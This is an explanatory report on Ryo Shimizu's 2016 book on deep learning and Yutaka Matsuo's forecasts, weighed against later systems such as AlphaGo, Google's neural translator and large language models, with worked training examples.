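# Ryo Shimizu's 2016 book "Yoku Wakaru Jinkō Chinō" and its picture of AI

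## The book, its author and the people he talked to

Ryo Shimizu's *よくわかる人工知能* (*Yoku Wakaru Jinkō Chinō*, roughly "Artificial Intelligence Made Clear") is a Japanese popular book about deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2010s. Its subtitle, 最先端の人だけが知っているディープラーニングのひみつ, means "the secrets of deep learning that only people at the cutting edge know". KADOKAWA, a large Japanese publisher, released the 327-page book in October 2016, priced at 1,700 yen. The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, classifies it as a work for general readers.

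Shimizu, a programmer who heads a software company, built the book partly from conversations with researchers. The publisher advertised it as an inside view of the AI business at the time and a chance to get ahead of 2025.

This report describes the book from its catalogue record, chapter headings and publisher's description. It takes the arguments and forecasts of Shimizu and the people around him from separate articles, slides, lectures and interviews. The distinction matters for Shimizu because his fullest statement in English comes from an article of March 2017, by which time he was reacting to events that came after the book.

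Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo researcher who appears in the first chapter of Shimizu's book, published an illustrated children's introduction with the same main title, *Yoku Wakaru Jinko Chino*, through PHP in December 2017.

### The author

When the book appeared, Shimizu was president and chief executive of UEI, which he had founded in 2003. He also headed a section in the chairman's office at Dwango, the internet company that ran the video site Niconico. He had previously worked at Dwango from 1998 until he founded UEI. The book's publisher, KADOKAWA, had belonged to the same corporate group as Dwango since 2014.

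In 2005 the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body whose work includes supporting software developers, recognised Shimizu as a "genius programmer/super creator", the agency's own title for the people it selects. According to the author note in the library's record, he specialised in AI research and development, centred on deep learning, and still wrote programs himself.

UEI had started this work in 2014, in a joint project with Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), a research company of the Sony group. Sony CSL's *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence* briefly describes the resulting programs, which were for handwriting, several kinds of image recognition and searching technical documents. In June 2017, eight months after the book, UEI, Sony CSL and a third company, WiL, founded a joint venture, GHELIA, based on that technology. Shimizu was its chief executive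 by October 2018, when GHELIA announced a partnership with Cogitai, an American company working on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward).

Shimizu's company was developing the kind of software the book was about and stood to gain if Japanese firms came to believe in deep learning, which is a reason to read his enthusiasm with some care. But he also had something to report, because he knew from daily work what the programs could and couldn't do.

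Shimizu has stayed in the field, and in 2026 AIdiver, an outlet that specialises in AI, interviewed him about programming with AI. By then, AI could write a clone of a spreadsheet program in half an hour. An article based on the interview, DeveloperZine's *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。* ("Culture is the art of using fewer tokens"), describes him as GHELIA's founder. In the second part of the interview, he argued that once engineers mostly wait for AI to finish the code, what remains for them is less their skill at programming than their being human.

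### Chapters and conversation partners

The contents list in the library's record stops early in the second chapter. Chapter 1, "AI and deep learning now", opens with a section headed "Why is deep learning revolutionary?" and goes on to the conversation with Matsuo. Chapter 2 is titled "How will deep learning change business?" Its first heading breaks off after the words for "which the four big IT companies are all making public". The missing noun is probably software. Google had released TensorFlow, its toolkit for building neural networks, for free in November 2015, and Microsoft and Amazon released their own toolkits in the following months.

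Matsuo is the only conversation partner in the list. The publisher's description also mentions "cutting-edge" researchers from Toyota and from supercomputer development, but doesn't give their names, posts or fields. Shimizu's 2017 article, *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, suggests why he wanted to talk to such people. It attributes the long neglect of machine learning to a lack of computers fast enough for it, which makes a supercomputer builder a natural person to ask about the future. It also counts Toyota among the big manufacturers that were investing in AI.

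Much more information is available about Matsuo, who put a short CV at the front of a set of English slides in July 2016 (Matsuo 2016). He took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2002, worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, spent time at Stanford's centre for the study of language and information from 2005, and returned to Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007. He listed his subjects as artificial intelligence, web engineering and deep learning. He was editor-in-chief at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the main scholarly body in the field, from 2012 to 2014, and directed its committee on ethical, legal and social issues from 2014. Shimizu's book lists him as a "project" associate professor, the usual English term for a Japanese university post tied to a particular programme or endowment.

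The publisher also claimed that these researchers were speaking "for the first time", which is hard to take literally in Matsuo's case, because he was already one of the field's most visible spokesmen in Japan. Two months before the book came out, he told The Japan Times that Japan, though behind Silicon Valley in ordinary internet services, still had "a great chance to compete" in deep learning (*Japan could take global lead in artificial intelligence, expert says*, 2016). His forecasts from that year are also recorded in some detail outside the book.

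Reviews of the book are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how readers received it. The prefectural libraries of Ishikawa, Aichi, Tottori and Okayama hold copies, and it was the only book listed in Shimizu's author note when he wrote for an international readership in April 2017. Neither fact shows that the explanations worked for the general readers they were meant for.

### Neural networks, training and deep learning

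A neural network is a program that consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the unit's output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant that shifts the sum up or down, and f is something as plain as "replace negative numbers by zero". The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last might give a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". What the network does with a picture depends on how its units are connected and on the weights, of which there may be millions.

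Nobody sets those weights by hand. They come from training. The network starts with random weights and gets an example for which the right answer is known, say a photograph with the label "cat". A formula measures how far the network's output is from the label; call that error L. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

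new w = old w − η · (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that scales the step. After many such steps over many examples, the network usually does well on pictures that were not used in training, which is the goal of training it.

Deep learning means training networks with many layers, which learn useful features from the data. A feature is a property a program uses to make a decision, such as an edge in a picture. In a deep network trained on photographs, units in the early layers typically learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects. Before deep learning, engineers designed most features by hand.

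*物理屋のための深層学習* ("Deep Learning for Physicists"), a useful short introduction for outsiders that the Physical Society of Japan published in 2019, describes deep learning as one method within machine learning, which extracts patterns and knowledge from data. In its rough chronology, researchers proposed neural networks in the middle of the twentieth century as a mathematical model of the animal brain, and later studied them as tools for learning from data. The field entered a new stage around 2006, as it became clear that networks learned much better with more layers. The paper uses "deep learning" as a collective name for the algorithms, techniques and know-how that came out of that period, not for a single invention.

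### Japan in 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions and moves from records of past games and from playing against itself. Until then, go had been one of the few board games at which the best humans still beat computers. In Japan, where go is a professional sport with newspaper sponsors, the match became the standard opening for discussions of AI. The publisher's description of Shimizu's book starts with a computer beating a professional go player. Matsuo began his lecture *加速する人工知能の進化と産業・社会への影響* ("The accelerating evolution of AI and its effects on industry and society"), given to a business audience on 7 November 2016, with the AlphaGo match, and Shimizu mentioned it in the second paragraph of his 2017 article.

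Japanese writers were by then calling the period the third AI boom. The first was in the 1950s and 1960s. The science ministry's official account (MEXT, 2024) ties the second to the Fifth Generation Computer Project, a large national programme that the trade ministry launched in 1982. The project trained many people for universities and companies, but the limits of practical use became clear and the boom ended. In a summer 2016 interview, Hitoshi Matsubara, then president of JSAI, also recalled the second boom ending in disappointment. Japan SPOTLIGHT nonetheless ran the interview under a hopeful headline, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Verge of Making Dreams Come True* (2016). Matsubara had some reason for hope, as he had organised matches of shogi (Japanese chess) between professionals and programs and had used an AI to write a novel.

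Shimizu's version of the history is harsher, and it looks wrong on one point. In his 2017 article, he wrote that Japanese researchers began to think about intelligent machines only in the mid-1980s, three decades after the Americans, using the founding of JSAI in 1986 as the marker. But MEXT dates Japanese research on language, speech and images from about 1960, and the Fifth Generation project began four years before JSAI was founded. Most readers of the article will probably conclude that Shimizu's real objection was to the neglect of neural networks.

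Shimizu had seen that neglect himself. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry asked him to help plan two sessions on deep learning for JSAI's annual meeting in June 2016, and while the planners were discussing titles, one academic joked that nobody would come to a session with "deep learning" in its name. This is one anecdote from a man who thought the universities were slow, and Matsuo's years as the society's editor-in-chief suggest that the neglect was not universal. Still, the anecdote fits Shimizu's recollection that deep learning made up only a small part of that meeting's programme.

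Outside the universities, by contrast, a general reader who picked up Shimizu's book in October 2016 had probably heard a good deal about AI but very little about how it worked. The physicists' 2019 introduction opens by reassuring readers who had grown suspicious of the field after press reports about lost jobs and the singularity, a supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress outruns human understanding. The government's Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy came out in March 2017, five months after Shimizu's book.

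That reader had also never used a chatbot like today's. Shimizu was enormously impressed when Google Translate switched to a neural network, which he dates to November 2016, a month after the book was published. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw directly on the other words. This design made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model in 2018 and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

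These later systems are large language models (LLMs), which are large neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Given "The capital of France is", an LLM assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Training still works as described above, in small steps that reduce an error. In October 2016, though, the famous successes of deep learning were in recognising images and speech and in playing games, so Shimizu and Matsuo had to reason from those about what would come next.

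## Why Shimizu saw deep learning as a break with earlier AI

Shimizu's book opens by asking why deep learning is revolutionary. The strongest answer available in 2016 was that a deep network learns its own features during training, whereas earlier systems relied on features that people chose.

### Who chooses the features

Suppose engineers want a program that can tell cats, dogs and wolves apart in photographs. They decide that round eyes mean a cat, narrow eyes with floppy ears a dog, and narrow eyes with pointed ears a wolf. A Siberian husky has narrow eyes and pointed ears, so the program labels it a wolf. Most people can see that a husky is a dog, but they would struggle to explain how they know, so they can't turn that knowledge into a rule. The engineers can add an exception for huskies, but they will need another for the next dog that doesn't fit the rules.

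In slides for Japan's communications ministry, Matsuo described this as the wall AI had run into. People had to study the subject closely and design the features themselves. He also listed the frame problem, which is that a program that runs on written-down knowledge can't easily determine which parts of that knowledge matter in a given situation.

One training step, worked through with numbers, shows what changes in a deep network. Take a single unit whose output should be 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. Its inputs are x₁ = 1 (how round the eyes are) and x₂ = 0.5 (how small the nose is). Its weights start at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, the constant b is 0.1, and f replaces negative numbers by zero. The output is

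y = f(0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1) = f(0.5) = 0.5

The picture does show a cat, so the target t is 1. Using half the squared difference as the error gives

L = ½(y − t)² = ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125

For each weight, the rate at which the error changes is (y − t) times the input that the weight multiplies. That is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 for w₁ and −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for w₂. With a step size η of 0.4, the new weights are

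w₁ = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4
w₂ = 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5

With b unchanged, the same picture now gives an output of 0.75, and the error falls to about 0.031, a quarter of what it was.

If this unit is the whole program, training can change only how much weight it gives to round eyes and small noses. If both turn out to be poor clues, the program can't replace them, because an engineer picked them.

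In a deep network, x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of earlier units. Before the update, the error changed with x₂ at a rate of (y − t) × w₂ = −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, so a larger x₂ would have reduced the error. The training program passes this rate back to the unit that produced x₂ and adjusts that unit's weights too. If one of the unit's inputs was a pixel of brightness 0.5, the rate for that pixel's weight is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, and the program raises the weight by 0.04. After millions of such steps, x₂ measures something that helps to pick out cats, though people may have no word for it.

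Image recognition was the best evidence that this worked. According to Matsuo's timeline for the communications ministry, deep learning won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Matsuo's slides for the trade ministry, *DL 産業論* ("The deep learning industry"), report that by 2015 machines made fewer errors than people, whose error rate was about 5.1%. That human figure came largely from one trained volunteer sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog, so it is a poor measure of human eyesight in general. But the programs had improved enormously in three years, and hand-designed features had not produced similar gains.

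### Three generations and three booms

In *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, Shimizu divided AI into three generations. The first was the British mathematician Alan Turing's idea of machine intelligence, which Shimizu took to include neural networks. Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* gives this some support, since it describes networks of simple units that could be trained. The second was research on signal and information processing, which Shimizu said still occupied more than 90% of AI researchers in 2017. The third was deep learning, which he dated from the early 2000s, when computers became fast enough for large networks.

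The usual Japanese account instead divides the history of AI into three booms. In slides for the trade ministry, Matsuo named each boom after its main idea. The first was the age of search and inference, when researchers wrote programs to prove theorems and play chess. The second was the age of knowledge, which typically produced expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, for example to diagnose an illness. The third, which he dated from 2013, is the age of machine learning and deep learning.

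Shimizu divides the history of AI into generations based on how ideas descended from one another, rather than into booms of money and enthusiasm, as Matsuo does. In Shimizu's account, deep learning continues Turing's work, and most of what Japanese laboratories did in between looks like a detour. The break between deep learning and earlier AI therefore looks sharper than it does in Matsuo's account.

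The second generation is also a very loose category. Shimizu credited it with the World Wide Web, which few people would call AI, and with Google's search engine. Yet his account leaves out the Fifth Generation project, Japan's largest investment in symbolic AI, meaning AI built from rules and knowledge that people write down. Matsuo puts the trade ministry's spending on the project at 57 billion yen.

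More seriously, the category lumps symbolic AI together with statistical methods, in which a program learns from data but people still design the features and the separate parts. Deep learning differs much more from symbolic AI than from these statistical methods. In both of Shimizu's main examples, AlphaGo and Google Translate, the strongest rival was already partly or wholly statistical.

### AlphaGo

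Shimizu wrote that the designers of earlier go programs had supplied the rules and tactics themselves. By 2015 this description was out of date. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explained that the strongest programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves by playing out many simulated games and concentrates on the moves that tend to win. These programs guided the search with simple statistics learned from experts' games, and had reached the level of a strong amateur.

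Go is too large to search completely. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts around 150 moves. AlphaGo's policy network gives a probability for each legal move, so the search can skip most of them. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games. On positions outside the training set, the network's first choice matched the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then made a copy and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted its weights to make the winning side's moves more likely. The improved network beat the original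 in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source go program.

Shimizu described this step as pitting the two networks against each other, which isn't quite right. The value network never played as an opponent. It learned afterwards from games that the policy network had played against itself, by the rule

change in weight ∝ (z − v) · (∂v/∂weight)

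where z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction. This is the same step as in the cat example, error times slope. It needed a lot of varied data. When DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the results: its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

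The finished program won 494 of 495 games against other go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal ones. It played Lee Sedol five months later.

Much of this came from learned features. DeepMind gave the networks some hand-designed inputs, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a standard capturing sequence called a ladder would work. But a policy network that received only the board and the recent moves still chose the same move as the experts 55.7% of the time, 1.3 points less than with all the inputs.

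Later in 2017, after Shimizu's article, DeepMind removed those inputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started from random play, took only the stones on the board as input and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for Shimizu's view than the program he wrote about.

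But AlphaGo Zero, the best go player in the world in 2017, still depended on lookahead search, a technique from the first AI boom that Shimizu's account leaves out. Before every move, it searched ahead using the rules of go that its programmers had written down. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, a larger version reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that had played Fan Hui.

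### Google's translation system

Translation is the better test of Shimizu's argument, because language was where, by his account, Japan had put most of its research money. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described a network with two main parts. The encoder, eight layers deep, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. The decoder, also eight layers deep, produces the translation one piece at a time. A smaller attention network between them calculates which parts of the source matter most for the next piece. If X is the source sentence and y₁, y₂ and so on are the pieces of the translation Y, the network computes

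P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

and training raises this probability for translations that people have written. Nobody tells the network what a verb is. Even the division of words into pieces comes from data, by a method that Google had first developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition.

Shimizu presented Google's new translation system as a rejection of standard language processing in favour of learning from examples. This is half right, because the system it replaced had also learned from examples. That older phrase-based statistical system collected matching phrases from translated texts and joined them together. Statistical methods had dominated the field for decades, so Google had stopped relying on hand-written grammar well before 2016. The new system replaced a set of separately designed parts with a single network trained from input text to output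 text. Shimizu was right to pick out this change, which is called end-to-end learning.

To measure the gain, Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For each language pair, they rated 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites.

| Direction | Human translators | Neural system | Phrase-based system | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
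| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

Google described this as a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the figure is not based on a count of errors. It comes from the last column, which shows how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. From English to Chinese, for example, it closed 0.559 points of a 0.952-point gap. The sentences were also fairly simple and came without context. Even so, a gain of this size in every translation direction is impressive.

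The improvement looks less dramatic in BLEU, an automatic score of how much a translation overlaps with a human one. On a public English–French test, a single neural model scored 38.95 and the best phrase-based system 37.0; for English–German, the scores were 24.61 and 20.7. Extra training to increase BLEU raised the French score of a group of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters saw no improvement (4.46 before, 4.44 after). The human ratings therefore support Shimizu's "giant leap" better than the BLEU scores do.

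None of the tests involved Japanese. *Google Translate Taps Into Neural Machine Translation* (Zeman, 2016) reported that Japanese was among the first eight languages Google switched over, so Shimizu was judging by what he and his colleagues saw on their screens. The system was also not purely end-to-end, because two hand-designed formulas helped it choose among candidate translations. One was meant to stop it favouring short sentences, and the other to penalise leaving out parts of the source. Together they raised the BLEU score on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4.

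### The case for analysing language

Shimizu's opponents believed that intelligence has a structure that people can work out logically and rebuild, and that language is a good place to start. He thought Google had left them to choose between accepting the new method and continuing with one that would lead nowhere. As evidence that they looked down on deep learning, he told the story of the academic's joke about session titles for the 2016 meeting, which he conceded took place before Google released its system. The academic may have been showing contempt, as Shimizu thought, or just weariness with a fashionable term.

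The other side had a good case, starting with the purpose of the research. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence distinguishes between building a machine that has human intelligence and getting machines to do things for which people use intelligence. Google's system succeeded at the second. A linguist who studies grammar to understand the mind learns little from a huge collection of weights that translates well.

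Takayuki Okatani (岡谷貴之, 2015), a supporter of deep learning, acknowledged in the preface to his textbook on the subject that nobody could convincingly explain why many layers work so well. He wrote that the only way to find out whether a network would suit a problem was to try it, and that when it failed, nobody could tell what was wrong. He saw little progress in this respect since the 1980s.

Google's own examples show why that matters. In one English sentence, a woman was spotted by "a dog walker trapped in the quarry". In the neural system's French translation, a dog sled was trapped in the quarry. In another sentence, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors, but in the French they had attracted them. Raters gave both translations 2 out of 6. They gave the old system 6 and 5 for the same sentences, although Wu and colleagues thought the 6 too generous. These mistakes are nasty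 because the French is fluent, so a reader who needs the translation can't see that it is wrong. In a system of written rules and dictionary entries, a programmer can look for the faulty entry and correct it, but a neural network has no such entry.

Explicit knowledge was also in everyday use, including at Google, but here too writing it by hand was becoming less common. Google's Knowledge Graph, a network of things and the relations between them, helps its search engine tell apart different things with the same name. According to the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), it held more than 18 billion relations in 2012. Google extracted these largely automatically. By contrast, Cyc, an American project to write down common sense mainly by hand, had reached only about 500,000 concepts after some three decades.

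### What later systems settled

Large language models have settled the practical part of the dispute in Shimizu's favour. They translate, answer questions and write fluent Japanese and English without being given a grammar of either language. Those who expected in 2016 that a machine would need one to use language well were wrong. The models have not settled the scientific part, because a model that writes good Japanese does not explain how Japanese works, and Okatani's complaint about failures that nobody can trace still applies to much larger networks.

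Explicit methods remain important where people can state exactly what counts as correct, most clearly in mathematics. The proof checker Lean, for example, tests whether each step of a proof written in its formal language follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules. Those rules are hand-written, in the tradition of the theorem provers of the first boom.

By 2026, AI systems were writing proofs for open research problems, and mathematicians were using Lean to check them. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the system can then try another. A proof has no gaps if every step passes, even when its approach is strange.

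A trained network proposes steps and a program with explicit rules tests them, much as in AlphaGo. This also avoids Okatani's complaint for this kind of work, because mathematicians can trust a proof without knowing why the network produced it, as long as they have checked that the formal statement matches what they meant. Translation has no equivalent of Lean, because no set of rules can decide whether a French sentence means the same as an English one. Catching a misplaced dog sled still takes a reader, human or machine, who knows both languages.

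## Whether machines had to see and act before they could use language

Matsuo didn't think Google Translate understood what it translated. In his lecture of 7 November 2016, the same month Google switched to its neural system, he said the program only calculated probabilities and picked a sentence accordingly. He expected real understanding of language to come last, after machines had learned to see and move. He made this forecast in lectures and slides, and may have put it differently in his conversation with Shimizu in the book.

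### Matsuo's order of progress

In the lecture, Matsuo said that deep learning would bring recognition first, then skilled movement, then language, much as a baby develops. He expected all of this by about 2030. He said automatic translation "in the true sense" would take 10 to 15 years, putting it between 2026 and 2031. In his slides from July 2016, he gave the same range with a question mark and divided the expected progress into six steps.

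| Step | What the machine learns to do | Uses Matsuo expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Images | Extract features from pictures | Diagnosis from scans, advertising |
| 2. Several kinds of data | Combine video with readings from sensors | Security, marketing |
| 3. Robotics | Relate its own actions to what it observes, and plan | Self-driving cars, logistics, building, farming |
| 4. Interaction | Find out about the world by trial and error | Care work, cooking, cleaning |
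| 5. Symbol grounding | Link words to the features it has learned | Translation |
| 6. Knowledge from language | Take in large amounts of text | Teaching, secretarial and office work |

Reading comes last in this plan. Matsuo wanted machines to read large amounts of text only after they could link words to things, presumably because he thought text would teach them little before that.

He kept moving the dates in his forecast. His slides for the communications ministry showed a timeline from September 2014, a revision from August 2015 with the comment that progress had been too fast, and another from December 2015. He then extended the December version beyond language to automatic programming and scientific discovery. He also warned that industry would lag research by two or three years, and by more where hardware or social institutions were involved. A fair test of his forecast therefore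 has to include laboratory results as well as products on sale.

### Why language was supposed to come late

The argument starts from the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the words in a program connect to the things they stand for. Matsuo explained it with a zebra in a University of Tokyo lecture of 16 December 2016, *人工知能の未解決問題とディープラーニング* ("Unsolved problems of AI and deep learning"). Someone who knows what horses and stripes are, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, will recognise the first zebra they see. A computer can store "zebra = horse + stripes" and still be unable to recognise a zebra.

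Machines also had little to connect words to. In the 1960s and 1970s, programs could already prove theorems and diagnose illnesses, but for decades none could stack blocks or recognise objects as well as a three-year-old. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Matsuo thought deep learning was overturning it.

The remaining premise is that a machine can't use language well without grounding. Matsuo's example was the sentence "He saw a woman in the garden with a telescope." Grammar allows either person to have the telescope. Most readers assume the man has it, because people use telescopes to look at things far away, and a translator into Japanese also has to decide who has it. Matsuo asked where a machine would get this knowledge. People couldn't type it all in, and he doubted that anyone had written it down.

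If words get their meaning from what people see and do, if good use of language depends on meaning, and if machines could neither see nor act well, then machines had to get better at seeing and acting before they could use language well.

Matsuo's own version of the claim relied more on seeing than on acting. He defined understanding a sentence as being able to turn it into a picture or a film, and back again. To translate from Japanese to English, a program would draw what the Japanese sentence described and then describe the drawing in English. Programs could already do simple versions of both steps. One had captioned a photograph "man in black shirt is playing guitar", and another had drawn a stop sign flying through a blue sky. None of this requires a robot, so even by his definition, language didn't obviously have to come after movement.

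Matsuo admitted that abstract ideas were difficult for this method. It is hard to see, for example, what picture could be used to translate "the contract is void unless both parties agree". But he had "no doubt" that some visual mechanism lay underneath.

Later events test the premise that using language well requires grounding, but they can't really test the claim about where words get their meaning. However well a program writes, someone can still say that it means nothing by its words.

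### Learning from text alone

LLMs took the route that Matsuo had put last, learning from enormous amounts of text without the steps before it.

Their training task, predicting the next word, is old. The simplest method is to count how often each word follows the previous few, but as Yusuke Miyao of the University of Tokyo explained in 2023, this soon fails. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or a trillion, three-word sequences, most of which never appear in any text. Counting also treats "he fetched his telescope" and "she fetched her telescope" as unrelated. A neural network uses weights instead of a table of counts, so training on one sentence can change its predictions for similar ones.

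Suppose the text so far is "He couldn't make out the woman at the far end of the garden, so he fetched his", and the next word in the training text is "telescope". To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model has only three words to choose from. A real model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more.

| Candidate | Probability before the step | Probability after the step |
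|---|---|---|
| telescope | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| umbrella | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| spoon | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The error, which researchers usually call the loss, depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

L = −ln p = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.693

If the model had given "telescope" a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. With a probability of 0.01, it would have been about 4.6.

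To get these probabilities, the network gives each word a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total for all the words. The rate at which the loss changes with a score is p − 1 for the correct word and p for each of the others. Here the rates are −0.5 for "telescope", 0.3 for "umbrella" and 0.2 for "spoon". Subtracting each rate from its score raises the score for "telescope" by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.2. This gives the second column of probabilities and reduces the loss to about 0.384. In practice, the training program changes the weights that produce the scores, as in the earlier cat example.

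A language model can learn that telescopes are for looking at distant things from stories, letters and instruction manuals in which people repeatedly use them that way, even if no sentence in the training text says so. Matsuo was right that nobody could type in all this knowledge, but it was already in writing, spread across millions of sentences about other things.

In slides from 2021, Matsuo reported that scores on GLUE, a set of English tests that include judging whether two sentences mean the same, had risen by about 25% in the two years from 2018 and passed the human score of 87.1. These tests are narrow, and passing them is a long way from holding a conversation, but the programs had learned mainly from text, without pictures or a robot.

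### From predicting text to following instructions

A model that has only learned to predict text isn't yet a good assistant. If a user types a question, the model may continue with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict them with the same loss as before. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers that this second network scores highly.

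ChatGPT came out of this kind of training. In a March 2023 paper for a government council, Matsuo described it as the 2020 model GPT-3 and its successor, GPT-3.5, tuned for conversation. He noted that researchers had been excited about GPT-3 since the summer of 2020, more than two years before the public saw ChatGPT.

Language models began to handle images later. In a common design, a network cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers like those the model already uses for words. The model then learns to predict text that fits both the picture and the preceding words. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, could handle images and speech as well as text.

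Developers also connected the models to tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search, and an ordinary program carries it out. The program then adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This helps with anything that training text can't contain, such as tomorrow's weather.

So these systems learned language first, then pictures, then how to act through software, which is close to the reverse of Matsuo's order.

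### How Matsuo changed his view

Matsuo had tried to bring language and perception together himself. From 2016 to 2020 he led a project on combining deep learning with symbol processing, with 58.6 million yen in direct funding. According to the project's final report, other researchers kept publishing the team's ideas first, and after the mid-term review the team changed its theme to world models, networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond.

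By 2022 he was describing the limits of AI quite differently. On 4 April he told the government's Tax Commission that GPT-3 could answer questions in natural conversation, and that DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote code about as well as an average competitor in programming contests. He said technical limits were still keeping self-driving cars off the streets. This was slightly too strong, since Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix, Arizona. He also said companies hadn't been able to automate their call centres completely.

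His explanation was that AI was weak at tasks that contain other tasks. Matsuo Lab's slides for the hearing give two examples, driving and conversations in which the machine also has to get some work done. The first is physical and the second is mostly language. Matsuo had put movement before language in 2016, but in 2022 he distinguished simple, uniform tasks with plenty of data from complicated ones, whether or not they involved a body. This seems to me to be the biggest change in his thinking, and a better description of what had happened.

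A year later he co-wrote a paper that reversed the old order by using language to teach a robot to act. Takashiro, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) had a language model write out the steps for throwing an object into a bin, then gave the text to a simulated one-armed robot that was learning the task from demonstrations. They wanted to know whether the text would help the robot learn from fewer demonstrations.

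In his slides of May 2024, Matsuo listed robots, medicine, law, manufacturing and public administration as fields in which Japan could use generative AI. At a round table the month before, he had predicted several more big breakthroughs and said that the technology would spread through society over 5, 10 or 20 years. He didn't say on either occasion that the 2016 order had been wrong.

### Language and robots in 2026

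In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download). That March, Matsuo showed an audience that it could solve mathematics problems from the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. In July 2026 a researcher on child language wrote in a publication of 日本心理学会 (2026), the Japanese Psychological Association, that AI had become more fluent than humans, who hesitate and make grammatical mistakes, but that it still makes things up. AI now also writes large programs and proves new theorems, abilities that Matsuo had placed after language and therefore well after cooking and cleaning.

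General-purpose household robots probably remain far behind language models, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about language. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes restaurant robots that make burgers and pizzas by repeating fixed steps, as factory robots have done for 50 years. Ishika Singh, a researcher profiled in the article, wanted to build a robot that could walk into a kitchen, find ingredients in the fridge and make dinner. In February 2026 the roboticist Akira Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University gave an invited talk on how robots might come to understand places and meanings. The talk suggests that people are still working on grounding in robots, but it doesn't measure how well the robots perform.

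One likely reason is that people had already written the text that LLMs learn from, whereas robot data has to come from robots that move. RT-X, a collection that Google DeepMind and many universities released in October 2023, covers 22 types of robot and more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. An attempt is a much bigger unit than a token, but the gap is still enormous.

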